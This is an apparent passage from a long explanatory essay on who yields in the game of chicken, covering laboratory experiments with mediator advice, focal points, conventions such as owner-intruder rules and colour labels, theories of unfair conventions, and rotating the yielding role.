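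To find out why the rest disobeyed, Cason and Sharma replaced one player in each pair with a robot that always followed its advice. Subjects then played the intended equilibrium. They may have done so because the robot was reliable or because they didn't envy its earnings. To separate these explanations, a further treatment kept the robots but paid their earnings to other human subjects. Subjects still played the intended equilibrium, even though yielding now gave another person the larger payoff. Cason and Sharma conclude that people disobey because they doubt what the other player expects and will do, not because they dislike the outcome. Duffy and Feltovich read the same study more loosely, as evidence that social preferences, doubt and mistakes all have some effect.

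The payoffs show why a little doubt about whether the other player would obey was enough to undermine advice to yield. A player who hears "yield" knows there is a 60% chance that the other heard "press on". If the other is sure to obey, yielding and pressing on are both worth 21 points. If the other obeys each kind of advice only 80% of the time, the chance that they press on drops to 56%, and pressing on is worth 22.8 points against 22.2 for yielding. Because the distribution is the best correlated equilibrium for this matrix, a player advised to yield only breaks even by obeying, even when the other is sure to obey. This was also true against a robot, but subjects seem to have followed the advice when the doubt was gone.

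### Four kinds of advice

The experiment by Duffy and Feltovich is the fullest test of which advice people will follow. It had 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, in 16 sessions of 12. Each subject played 20 rounds with advice and 20 without, against changing and anonymous partners, and half the sessions began with the advice rounds. Each session drew its advice from one of four distributions. The instructions gave the odds and made clear that the advice was optional, but did not mention that following it might benefit the subjects.

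| Advice | Both press on | One presses on, one yields | Both yield | Each player's payoff if both obey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 6.33 |
| Lottery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Bad | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4.80 |
| Attractive | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 6.80 |

The first three are correlated equilibria, though players who follow the bad advice earn less than the 5.4 points of the mixed equilibrium. The attractive advice would earn players the most if they followed it, but it isn't an equilibrium, because a player who hears "yield" can be 89% sure that the other heard it too, and would do better to press on. Duffy and Feltovich included it to detect subjects who obey to please the experimenter, or because the payoff from mutual obedience is high.

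| Advice | Obeyed "press on" | Obeyed "yield" | Obeyed overall | One pressed on, one yielded | Both pressed on | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 49.7% | 15.9% | 5.39 |
| Good | 73.5% | 73.2% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 14.0% | 5.44 |
| Lottery | 56.7% | 77.7% | 67.2% | 56.5% | 11.3% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 47.7% | 63.1% | 54.1% | 48.1% | 19.2% | 5.18 |
| Attractive | 51.1% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 46.9% | 16.9% | 5.35 |

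Whether subjects obeyed depended on the advice. Under the attractive advice, subjects told to yield did so about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts, and overall obedience had fallen to 51% by the last five rounds. Bad advice also had little effect, although following it is in theory an equilibrium, just as following the good advice is. Under the good advice and the lottery, subjects obeyed clearly more often than they would have by accident, and obedience rose slightly to 76% and 70% respectively in the last five rounds.

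The recommendations had a modest effect on outcomes, raising the share of pairs that reached a pure equilibrium by 7 or 8 percentage points. Both players obeyed in only 53% of pairs under the good advice and 45% under the lottery, because one disobedient player is enough to spoil the recommended outcome. The mediator never advised both players to press on, yet 14% of pairs did so under the good advice and 11% under the lottery. Players should have earned more under the good advice than under the lottery but earned slightly less, though none of the differences in average payoff is statistically significant. The statistical evidence is weak in any case, because there were only four sessions per treatment. Obedience would be higher than predicted in all four by luck one time in sixteen, and Duffy and Feltovich count that result as significant.

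Under good advice, players did not always obey, but they did so often enough to make obeying worthwhile. In this matrix, a player should yield if the other presses on more than 40% of the time. At the observed rates, a player told to yield faced an opponent who pressed on about half the time, and one told to press on faced an opponent who did so 27% of the time, so both did best to obey. Under the attractive advice, the two figures were 41% and 39%, so a player's own advice was almost useless. Subjects who obeyed more often earned higher payoffs under the good advice and the lottery, but not under the other two.

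Subjects were slow to learn from how following or ignoring advice had turned out. They treated their next piece of advice the same way 65% of the time after a choice that proved to be the best reply, and 61% of the time after one that turned out badly. A longer record of success with obeying made them more likely to obey, but it explained very little of the variation in whether they did.

Another possible reason for the differences between treatments, suggested by a referee, is that subjects ignored the bad advice and the attractive advice because they couldn't work out what it implied about the other player. With the good advice or the lottery, a player who hears their own advice can infer that the other heard "press on" with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. With the bad advice the probabilities are in thirds, and with the attractive advice they are in ninths. The experiment can't separate this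 explanation from the one based on payoffs. Advice for a larger group would usually require even harder inferences.

### Knowing what the other player heard

In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, the good advice and the lottery had different expected payoffs, so it is hard to tell which is easier to follow. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) uses payoffs that remove this difference. Each player gets 14 points if both yield and 2 if both press on. If only one yields, that player gets 11 and the other gets 17. Players who always follow the recommendations then average 14 points each under either device, and no correlated equilibrium gives more.

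Ninety-six subjects at the University of York played 20 rounds with changing partners. Half received advice from a lottery over the two pure equilibria, and half received advice drawn with equal probability from the three outcomes other than disaster. All subjects saw only their own advice, but those in the lottery group could always infer the other player's.

| Device | Obeyed "press on" | Obeyed "yield" | Obeyed overall |
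| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 69.2% | 87.7% | 78.4% |
| Private advice | 65.2% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

Only the difference in obedience to "yield" is statistically significant. Bone and colleagues attribute it to how many points a player can expect to lose by disobeying. A player who hears "yield" in the lottery knows that the other player heard "press on", and loses 9 points by pressing on too. Under private advice the other player may have heard "yield" as well, so the expected loss is only 3 points. Obedience to the lottery rose from 76% in the first ten rounds to 81% in the last ten, while obedience to the private advice fell from 74% to 69%.

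These figures overstate the effect of the advice to yield. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, players yield 75% of the time without any advice. The private device's 75.4% is about the same, and the lottery's 87.7% is only 13 points higher. Players followed advice to press on less often, but in equilibrium they would press on only 25% of the time without it. Bone and colleagues ran no treatment without advice, so the comparison relies on theory, but it suggests that much of the advice's effect came from persuading favoured players to press on. Even so, in the lotteries of the two experiments, 43% and 31% of players advised to press on yielded instead.

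Players also have reasons to yield that are unrelated to the advice. In the York game, yielding guarantees at least 11 points, while pressing on risks ending up with 2. Bone and colleagues also suggest that some players who dislike inequality hope that all players will yield. An earlier version of this work compared chicken with other games. Later papers cite it as finding that recommendations work less well when there is a cooperative outcome that the mediator does not recommend.

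The wording of the advice also matters. *Coordination via correlation* (2017) studied Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Players coordinated better with direct messages than with indirect ones, according to Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*. A mediator therefore does better to say "yield" than to send a signal that players must decode.

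Having people commit to the advice beforehand looks less promising. Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2020) let subjects either commit to following a device's recommendations or choose freely, in a game where the device offered both players more than the pure Nash equilibrium. According to Friedman and colleagues, only a small and declining share chose the device, and play eventually came close to the Nash equilibrium. The game was not chicken, but the result suggests that players may refuse to bind themselves even to a scheme that would benefit them all.

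### When the yielder gets much less

A fair lottery gives the players equal chances but unequal results. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal tested whether people accept this in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (2018), using six versions of Battle of the Sexes. When one player takes the favoured action and the other gives way, the first gets *M* points and the second gets a smaller amount, *n*. Otherwise both get nothing. The game differs from chicken mainly in that players get nothing when both give way. Each round, the computer recommended one of the two pure equilibria at even odds.

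Suppose a player who is behind feels each point of the gap as a loss of *α* points. If the other player follows the recommendation, yielding is worth *n* − *α*(*M* − *n*) and refusing is worth nothing. So the player yields only if *α* is at most *n*/(*M* − *n*). A player who cares only about money has an *α* of zero and will yield however small *n* is.

Three of the games kept *n* at 1 and raised *M* from 7 to 10 to 13, which widened the gap without changing what a subject lost by refusing. Another three kept the gap at 6 and lowered *n* from 7 to 4 to 1, which reduced that loss. Subjects obeyed unfavourable advice less often when the gap was wider and when they had less to lose by refusing. They nearly always obeyed favourable advice. Anbarcı and colleagues conclude that some subjects knowingly gave up a positive but unequal payoff so that both players would get nothing.

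In another treatment, one player in each pair decided whether the pair would receive advice. The model predicts that players will ask for advice less often when the results are more unequal, but how often they asked did not differ systematically. People may therefore accept a lottery readily and resist only once they have lost it. Unequal odds seem to reduce obedience less than unequal results do. According to Anbarcı and colleagues, Kurz and colleagues (2017) varied how likely each player was to be favoured and found little effect on obedience.

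The two chicken lotteries are consistent with this. In both, the yielder ends up 6 points behind. A player who refuses to yield loses 3 points in Duffy and Feltovich's matrix, where subjects followed the advice to yield 78% of the time, and 9 points in Bone and colleagues' game, where they followed it 88% of the time. The comparison is rough, because players in Bone and colleagues' game would yield more often even without advice. It is also uncertain how strongly people dislike being behind. In Duffy and Feltovich's matrix, the model predicts that anyone whose *α* is above 1/2 will refuse. Anbarcı and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% of people are above that level, but subjects refused only 22% of the time.

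The result is harder to reconcile with Cason and Sharma's robot experiment, where subjects obeyed even when another person received the larger payoff, possibly because they saw only their own advice. A subject told to yield had a 40% chance that both players would earn 39 points, whereas in Anbarcı's games a subject who yielded was certain to earn less than the other player. If that explanation is right, a mediator faces a trade-off. Hiding the other player's advice makes people resent yielding less, but it also makes refusing less risky, and the second effect appears to have been stronger in the York experiment.

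### Designing the advice, or doing without it

People may disobey because they don't understand why a device works. *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having subjects design one. Each subject set the probabilities of a device's recommendations to two robots, and had five attempts at each of five games, two of them versions of chicken. The robots obeyed only if doing so maximised their expected payoff. The designer earned nothing unless the robots followed every recommendation. If they did, the designer's earnings rose with the payoff of the worse-off robot.

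In the two chicken games, 93% and 96% of subjects designed a device that the robots would obey, but only 18% and 30% found the best one. Subjects' first attempts tended to recommend mutual yielding too often, but by the last attempt they recommended it less often than they could have. Ordinary people can therefore learn that a mediator can't just recommend the best outcome for the group. Anufriev and colleagues used robots to remove any doubt about how the players would behave, so their results don't show that people would obey the same devices.

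Players who meet repeatedly can also fall into a correlated pattern without any advice. Friedman and colleagues had 136 subjects play chicken online in fixed pairs for 50 periods at a time. Each player got 100 if both pressed on and 500 if both yielded. If only one yielded, that player got 200 and the other got 600. Every subject's screen showed how well each action had done. One version showed the average payoff the subject had received from each action. The other also included what the subject would have earned by switching, assuming the partner had behaved the same way. Some subjects saw little else, while others also saw their own payoff matrix and their partner's past choices and payoffs. The table covers the last 30 periods.

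| Other information | Figures shown for each action | Both pressed on | One pressed on, one yielded | Both yielded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | What switching would have earned | 7% | 85% | 7% |
| Little | Actual averages | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| More | What switching would have earned | 17% | 26% | 58% |
| More | Actual averages | 23% | 34% | 44% |

If both players randomised independently, as the mixed equilibrium requires, exactly one would yield 50% of the time. The 85% in the first row shows that pairs coordinated well without a mediator, even though they knew little about their partners. Pairs with more information collided more often, and they also yielded together more often, which pays better but isn't an equilibrium of a single round. When Duffy and Feltovich's subjects changed partners and received no advice, their choices were statistically independent of each other.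 Playing the same partner repeatedly seems to have given pairs a shared history, without which they would need a mediator to coordinate.

### From pairs to larger groups

A few experiments have involved more than two players, but in games other than chicken. Moreno and Wooders (1998) studied a three-player game of matching pennies in which two players had the same interests and all three could exchange messages beforehand. Duffy and Feltovich report that the two allies' choices were highly correlated. Palfrey and Pogorelskiy (2019) found support for correlated equilibrium in a voting game where members of the same party could communicate. In both games, the players who coordinated were on the same side, whereas in chicken each player wants somebody else to yield. Surveys of this literature by Friedman and colleagues and by Anufriev and colleagues list no experiment in which a mediator advised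 more than two players of chicken.

The two-player results suggest that people in larger groups will often follow advice to yield, even if they can't be punished for disobeying, provided that obeying is in their interest when others obey. The results also suggest that people will ignore advice that doesn't meet this condition, even if everyone would get more by following it. Assuming the same obedience rates in larger groups is much riskier, but applying them to the five-player game shows roughly how quickly small lapses add up.

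Suppose a public lottery picks two of the five players to press on, and each player independently obeys as often as subjects did in Duffy and Feltovich's lottery. All five would obey in 15% of rounds. Exactly two would press on in 37% of rounds, compared with 34% if everyone randomised as in the mixed equilibrium, and three or more would press on in 24%, compared with 27.5%. Each player would average 7.18 points, roughly halfway between 6.81 in the mixed equilibrium and 7.6 under full obedience.

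The best private advice does worse. It would give each player 8.54 points if everyone obeyed, but only 6.33 at the obedience rates from Duffy and Feltovich's good advice, less than players would get in the mixed equilibrium with no advice. Three or four players receive advice to yield each time, and if each ignores it 27% of the time, an average of slightly more than two players press on. In both calculations each player would still do best to obey, so obedience might improve with practice. Under the lottery, though, a yielder would expect 1.58 others to press on, barely above the 1.5 at which yielding becomes worthwhile.

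The stakes were also very small. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment a point was worth a dollar, but only one round in each half counted towards payment, so a subject who collided instead of yielding lost three dollars if that round was drawn and nothing otherwise. Bone and colleagues paid three pence a point for every round, so the same mistake cost 27 pence. Higher stakes might make people more careful to yield, since a collision would cost more, but they would also make the favoured player's advantage harder to accept. The subjects also differed from organisations that know one another, because they were anonymous students who had a new partner each round and gained no reputation for giving way.

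## When does a visible difference or a custom settle who yields?

Players can also take their roles from something they already see, rather than from a mediator's messages. Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, as *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet, 2021) recounts. Meeting there is no better than meeting anywhere else, but people choose the station because they expect others to think of it and to expect the same of them. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

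Finding a meeting place is easier than chicken, because both people want the same thing. Schelling also tried games where the players preferred different outcomes. In one, A and B each chose heads or tails and won only if they matched. Heads paid A $3 and B $2, and tails paid the reverse. According to Wikipedia's *Focal point (game theory)*, 16 of 22 people playing A and 15 of 22 playing B chose heads.

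In another game, three players called A, B and C each wrote down the three letters in some order. If all three orders matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Nine of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote "ABC". If one A, one B and one C were drawn at random, all three would have written it 55% of the time. The exercise was informal and the numbers are small, but nearly all the Cs put themselves last, presumably because they saw no other order that all three would think of.

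### Any label will do if everyone uses it

Suppose the five players in the worked example know one another's ages, and everyone expects the two eldest, A and B, to press on. Those expectations select one of the ten pure equilibria, so no player gains by departing from it.

Age is an arbitrary choice. The players could use height or order of arrival instead, and each would still do best to follow the rule if the others did. The choice affects only who gets 10 points and who gets 6. The rule doesn't have to reflect merit or need, and the players don't have to approve of it.

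But a ranking alone does not settle who yields. Ten rules use age, one for each pair of ranks that could press on. Hardly anyone would think of the rule that the second-eldest and the youngest press on. Players might consider only the two most prominent rules, that the two eldest press on or that the two youngest do, but they would still have to choose between them.

People also differ in many ways at once. If A and B are the eldest while C and D are the tallest, A and B have a reason to argue for age, and C and D for height. If each of them goes by the trait that favours them, all four press on and get −2 each, while E yields and gets −6.

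A label with only two values must also divide the group in the right proportion. Suppose five players follow the rule that those in red press on and those in blue yield. The rule works if two wear red. If three wear red, each of them expects the other two to press on and would do better to yield. If only one wears red, each blue player would gain a point by pressing on, but the four of them can't use colour to decide which one should. Two players don't have this problem, because any difference between them separates one from the other.

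Payoffs can draw attention to an outcome even when a player would gain by departing from it. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review, distinguishes cues that come from the payoffs, such as an equal split, from other cues. In one of Schelling's exercises, two people each claimed part of $100 and got nothing if their claims added up to more, and 36 of 40 claimed half. In the five-player game, the equal outcome that stands out is for everyone to yield, but a player who expects the others to yield does better by pressing on.

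### How a solution becomes a convention

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains how a group can keep a solution once it has found one. In his account, people follow a convention because they expect others to, and this must be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A convention may begin with an agreement, a focal point or luck. Precedent then sustains it, because people expect others to do what they did last time.

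Chicken fits Lewis's account of convention awkwardly. He requires an equilibrium in which nobody would be better off if any one person, themselves included, had acted differently. Driving on the left qualifies, because each driver also wants the other drivers to keep left. In the five-player game, a yielder does best to follow the rule, but would get 9 points instead of 6 if one of the favoured players broke it and yielded too. Robert Sugden's wider definition, in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), covers chicken because it counts any stable equilibrium as a convention if the game has more than one.

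Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, treats a norm as two rules for reacting to a signal. One prescribes the player's own action and the other describes what the opponent will do. With two signals and two actions, there are 16 such norms. The paper builds on a proof by Morsky and Akçay (2019) that a norm can be evolutionarily stable only if the behaviours it prescribes and describes are best replies to each other.

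In chicken, the norm of obeying a traffic light passes this test only if the lights don't stop both drivers too often. If the lights are never green for both, the limit on how often they can be red for both is *B*/(*B* + 2*T*), the same as for a mediator. A custom of following signals can therefore spread by imitation, without anyone designing it, but it can't get both drivers to yield more often than a mediator could.

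### Owners and intruders

Animals also settle many disputes without fighting, although they can't agree on a rule beforehand. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, consider two animals that want the same resource. Winning it adds *V* to an animal's expected offspring, and an injury subtracts *D*. If both animals escalate, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each expects (*V* − *D*)/2. If one escalates and the other only displays, the first gets *V* and the second retreats with nothing. If both display, each expects *V*/2. When *D* is greater than *V*, this is a game of chicken in which escalating corresponds to pressing on.

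A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that follows it can resist any rare alternative. Let E(*J*, *I*) be the payoff to an animal that plays *J* against one that plays *I*. Then *I* is stable if, for every alternative *J*, either

E(*I*, *I*) > E(*J*, *I*),

or these two are equal and E(*I*, *J*) > E(*J*, *J*).

If the animals cannot tell their positions apart, the only stable strategy is the mixed equilibrium, in which each escalates with probability *V*/*D*.

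Suppose that one animal arrived first and both know it. Maynard Smith and Parker call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither the value of the resource nor the chance of winning a fight. They doubt that any real difference fully meets this condition, but they study the pure case and show that such a difference could settle contests by convention alone.

The first animals to follow the rule "escalate if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder" meet almost nobody but randomisers. Escalating and displaying do equally well against a randomiser, so these animals do exactly as well as everyone else and the second condition has to break the tie. When two rule-followers meet, they never fight and each is the owner half the time, so each averages *V*/2. A randomiser that meets a rule-follower averages only *V*/*D* times *V*/2, because it sometimes fights an owner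 that won't retreat and sometimes only displays against an intruder that would have retreated. With *V* = 2 and *D* = 6, the rule-follower averages 1 and the randomiser 1/3.

The rule therefore spreads. Once everyone follows it, an intruder that escalates gets (*V* − *D*)/2, which is negative, instead of 0, and an owner that only displays gets *V*/2 instead of *V*. The mixed equilibrium is stable only if no animal bases its behaviour on its role. Evolutionary stability depends on which alternatives can arise, and a visible role adds alternatives that do better.

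The opposite rule, under which the intruder escalates and the owner retreats, is just as stable. In practice the owner often has more to gain, because it has built a nest or learned the territory. Maynard Smith and Parker examine this case in a war of attrition, a contest won by the animal that persists longer. Either rule can still be stable, but a population that starts out ignoring roles evolves towards the common-sense rule, in which the owner persists. A difference in stakes can therefore determine which convention arises, even if it is too small to explain why the loser gives way.

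An owner's claim also depends on how the owner would fight if an intruder challenged it. Parker and Rubenstein point out in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that a role rule is stable only if this reserve behaviour is damaging enough. Nobody normally sees this behaviour when everybody follows the rule.

The argument also assumes that each animal is sometimes the owner and sometimes the intruder. Animals that are always intruders and have no prospect of finding an empty territory have almost no chance of reproducing if they retreat. For them, the value of winning, *V*, may exceed the harm from an injury, *D*. The contest is then no longer chicken, and they do best to fight.

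The laboratory experiment in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* supports the central prediction. People played chicken continuously for 120 seconds at a time. Their play converged closely to the mixed equilibrium when they all belonged to one population, but moved clearly towards an asymmetric equilibrium when the experimenters matched the same people across two separate populations with the same payoffs. *Discriminating by Tagging* applies a similar model to domestic fowls, prompted by an experiment in which marked birds received more pecks than unmarked ones. In each of the model's two stable outcomes, one type suffers more attacks, whatever its share of the flock.

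### Labels lose force when payoffs differ

People who play only once have no time to evolve towards a rule, so a label has to coordinate them on the first try. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how well labels do this. Subjects tried to pick the same building as a partner, and one of the choices was the Sears Tower, then the most famous building in Chicago. When each partner would get $100 whichever building they both picked, 90% of 60 subjects chose the tower. At that rate, two subjects paired at random would pick the same building 82% of the time.

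The experimenters then made the payoffs $100 and $101, so that each partner would earn a dollar more at a different building. Only 60% of 99 subjects now chose the tower. If both partners chose it at that rate, they would meet 52% of the time, hardly more often than if each had tossed a coin.

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* suggests an explanation based on level-k thinking, in which some players act on a first impulse and others respond to what they expect such players to do. The first impulse is to choose the famous name when payoffs are equal, but it may be to choose the building with the higher payoff for oneself when they are unequal. If both players follow that selfish impulse, they go to different buildings. They also go to different buildings if both think one step further and give way because they expect the other to be selfish.

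According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, Schelling conjectured that labels work when private interests are secondary to the need to coordinate. A difference of one dollar in a hundred should be secondary, so the result counts against his conjecture. His own heads-or-tails players coordinated somewhat better with a much larger difference, but there were only 44 of them.

Raising the stakes doesn't appear to help when payoffs are unequal. In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes made people more likely to choose the salient option when payoffs were equal. With unequal payoffs, stakes made no difference, and players coordinated about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts.

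Players in these games try to match and face no risk of collision. The results are still discouraging for chicken, where the two roles always differ in payoff, usually by far more than 1%. A colour or seating order that nobody has used before will probably not be enough to settle a one-time encounter.

### Standing out and having a lower cost

People who play repeatedly can turn a label into a custom. In the second experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues, 240 people in Utrecht played the volunteer's dilemma for 48 rounds in fixed groups of three. Each member received 80 cents in a round if at least one of them volunteered, and volunteering normally cost 50 cents. One member of every group stood out. In some groups, this member's part of the screen was pink while the others' were blue, and all three had the same cost. In other groups, volunteering cost this member 30 or 60 cents instead. The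 role either stayed with one person throughout or moved at random each round.

The table shows the percentage of rounds in which a group kept to each pattern. A round counts only if it is part of a run of at least three rounds with exactly one volunteer each. Each row covers 16 groups, except the first, which covers 32 groups from the earlier experiment.

| What made one member stand out | Role | That member always volunteers | Two members take turns | All three take turns |
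| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower cost (30 cents) | Fixed | 30.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Lower cost (30 cents) | Random | 54.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Colour only | Fixed | 0.0 | 15.7 | 41.7 |
| Colour only | Random | 17.9 | 10.6 | 24.9 |
| Higher cost (60 cents) | Fixed | 1.0 | 16.7 | 31.9 |
| Higher cost (60 cents) | Random | 2.0 | 10.9 | 27.2 |

Making one player stand out by colour did not make that player the regular volunteer. When the colour was fixed, the pink player did not volunteer alone for three rounds in a row in any of the 16 groups. Giving one player a lower cost of volunteering did make solitary volunteering the most common pattern, whether that role was fixed or random.

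With a fixed colour, the reason is probably the unequal result. A pink player who always volunteered would earn 30 cents a round while the others earned 80. If they took turns, each would average about 63. When the colour moved at random, following it would also have earned everyone an average of about 63 cents, but groups still followed it in only 18% of rounds. They took turns in 25%, a difference that could easily be chance. Przepiorka and colleagues can't say whether these groups were unwilling to follow the colour or simply found it confusing.

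Unlike a difference in colour, a difference in cost lets the group earn more when the right member volunteers. The group earns 210 cents in total when the member with the 30-cent cost volunteers, and 190 when anyone else does. If the role moves at random, each member can also expect a fair share of the gain, averaging 70 cents a round. The rate at which exactly one member volunteered rose from 30% to 54% when the role moved. These rates come from two different experiments, and the earlier one grouped people with similar attitudes to sharing, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

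The experiment does not show that cost would work without prominence, because a member with a uniquely low cost always stands out. The higher-cost treatment also does not simply reverse the lower-cost one, because the cost difference was 10 cents instead of 20 and choosing the costliest volunteer would have wasted money. But the colour treatment rules out the simplest reading of Schelling, in which it is enough that everyone notices the same person.

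### Red players and blue players

An arbitrary colour had a much stronger effect in Sydney. For *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) ran 32 sessions with 640 subjects, mostly students. In their version of chicken, each player lost 2 Australian dollars if both pressed on and gained 1 if both yielded. If only one yielded, that player got nothing and the other gained 2. These are the biologists' payoffs with *V* = 2 and *D* = 6, so players press on one-third of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

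In 24 of the sessions, each subject drew a red or a blue card from a pack that an instructor had shuffled in front of everyone, so they could all see that the colours were random. Subjects then played 32 rounds against changing opponents, half of whom shared their colour. Before each round they learned their opponent's colour, and afterwards their screens showed how often the reds and the blues had pressed on.

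In 15 of the 16 colour sessions that began with chicken, players of one colour came to press on more often than players of the other when the two met. This took about 16 rounds on average. Blue players pressed on more often in nine sessions and red players in six, as one would expect if neither colour had an initial advantage.

Over all 32 rounds, favoured players pressed on in 62% of their meetings with the other colour, and disadvantaged players in 26%. A player in this game should yield if the opponent presses on more than a third of the time. Each colour was therefore making the better reply on average, which is what a convention requires. These rates imply that a favoured player earned about 94 cents in such a meeting and a disadvantaged player about 22. (The paper's two payoff tables put the favoured player's earnings lower, at 66 and 88 cents.)

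The labels divided the gains unequally, but they also reduced waste. Both players pressed on in 21% of meetings in these sessions, against 29% in the sessions that began with chicken but had no colours. Average earnings were 36 cents a round with colours and 13 cents without. Even the disadvantaged players averaged more than 13 cents, though everyone earned well below the mixed equilibrium payoff of 67 cents. The comparison without colours had only four sessions, so the difference between having colours and not having them is less certain than the pattern within the colour sessions.

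The inequality persisted when subjects next played 32 rounds of a version with a third option. If both players chose it, each earned 3 dollars, but each also had a reason to press on instead. The same colour stayed ahead in all 15 sessions. The next table covers the last 11 rounds and omits the less common outcomes. It also includes one more session, in which a convention formed even though subjects played the three-option game first.

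| Meeting between | Both pressed on | One pressed on, one yielded | Both chose the third option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two favoured players | 51% | 9% | 4% |
| Two disadvantaged players | 2% | 4% | 90% |
| One of each | 8% | 81% | 0.5% |
| Any two players, in sessions without a convention | 22% | 6% | 8% |

In the second game, the disadvantaged colour earned almost as much as the favoured colour, about 70 cents a round against 76 or 77, because disadvantaged players cooperated with one another while favoured players fought one another. The convention still held whenever the two colours met, but it no longer determined who did well overall.

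An arbitrary colour produced a regular yielder in Sydney and not in Utrecht. This may be because the games differed, but the players also had different options. The Utrecht groups stayed together and could take turns yielding, whereas Sydney's subjects faced a new, anonymous opponent each round and could not. Sydney's subjects also had running figures on each colour, which let a small early difference reinforce itself.

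In eight colour sessions in Sydney, subjects played the three-option game first, and a colour convention formed in only one session. When those subjects went on to ordinary chicken, conventions formed in four of the eight sessions. These results also suggest that an unfair rule takes hold mainly where people have not first seen a fairer one they might reach together.

### Does an unfair convention last?

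According to Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis, Sugden follows David Hume in arguing that people come to regard an established convention as just. They are uncomfortable with a rule that is both arbitrary and bad for them, so they find or invent a principle that justifies it. On this view, those who yield eventually enforce their own disadvantage because they think the others are entitled to press on.

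Some of the Sydney results fit this account. Disadvantaged players who expected an opponent of their own colour to choose the third option chose it themselves 99% of the time, but favoured players with the same expectation did so only 25% of the time. Favoured players may have come to feel entitled to more than an equal share. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis call the argument "at best, suggestive", since the disadvantaged players could instead have come to think of themselves as a team. The experimenters also asked subjects only what they expected opponents to do, not what they thought was fair.

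Peyton Young explains how conventions last or end without assuming any change in moral beliefs. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), people respond to a sample of others' recent actions and occasionally make mistakes. Enough mistakes close together will overturn any convention, so none is permanent. In the long run, the population spends most of its time in whichever convention takes the most mistakes to overturn. In a bargaining model that Young built with Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein, *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001), the same process favours an equal split in the long run, but meaningless tags can still produce an unequal regime that lasts for a very long time.

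Equality is less likely in chicken than in that bargaining game, because chicken has no equal pure equilibrium to move to. "Red presses on" and "blue presses on" are mirror images, so both are equally hard to upset. Occasional mistakes would lead the population to switch between them at long intervals. With the Sydney payoffs, a red convention gives way once reds expect more than a third of blues to press on against them. A single blue who rebels in a large crowd doesn't change the convention, and he gets −2 instead of 0 each time he meets a red who presses on. Blues would have to rebel together, but each would prefer that the others take the losses.

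In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), Cailin O'Connor agrees with Young that inequality can arise without prejudice or any real difference between groups. Social categories such as gender help people coordinate when they must take different roles, so groups that use them do better than groups that don't, even if one category does much worse than the other. Because each person does best to conform, showing that a rule based on these categories is arbitrary is not enough to end it, and changing it is likely to require continuing effort. The dispute with Sugden is therefore partly about how to change such a rule. Argument might weaken it if it depends on people believing it is just, but if it depends only on expectations, people have to change what they expect of one another at the same time.

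Group size may affect who gets the worse role. Members of a minority meet members of the majority more often than the reverse, so they may adapt faster. A group that adapts faster can lose by being first to learn to yield (the Red King effect) or gain by being first to learn to press on (the Red Queen effect). Amadae and Watts (2022) apply these ideas to the hawk–dove game and systemic discrimination in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*. *Power struggles* uses a simulated hawk–dove game to study how discrimination can emerge between groups that begin with no differences.

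All three theories concern large populations, and a convention among five players who know one another is easier to challenge. Suppose A and B normally press on, and C visibly stops yielding. C now gets 5 points a round instead of 6, and A and B get 5 instead of 10. D and E fall from 6 points to 1. If A backs down, A gets 6 and C gets 10, so C risks one point a round for a possible gain of four. A and B would each rather the other backed down, so they are now playing chicken with each other too. Whether C's challenge succeeds depends on who gives up first, and the label that originally favoured A and B can settle that only if C still expects them to act on it.

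## Can the players take turns at yielding?

A player who has to yield every time has a lasting reason to challenge the arrangement. If the five players meet repeatedly, they can remove that reason by taking turns at pressing on. They could, for example, repeat the following rotation.

| Round | Press on | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B | C, D, E |
| 2 | C, D | A, B, E |
| 3 | A, E | B, C, D |
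| 4 | B, C | A, D, E |
| 5 | D, E | A, B, C |

Each player presses on in two rounds out of five. It gets 10 points in those rounds and 6 in the other three, an average of 7.6. A new public lottery in every round would give the same average, but some players would get ahead by luck. The rotation gives every player the same total after every five rounds.

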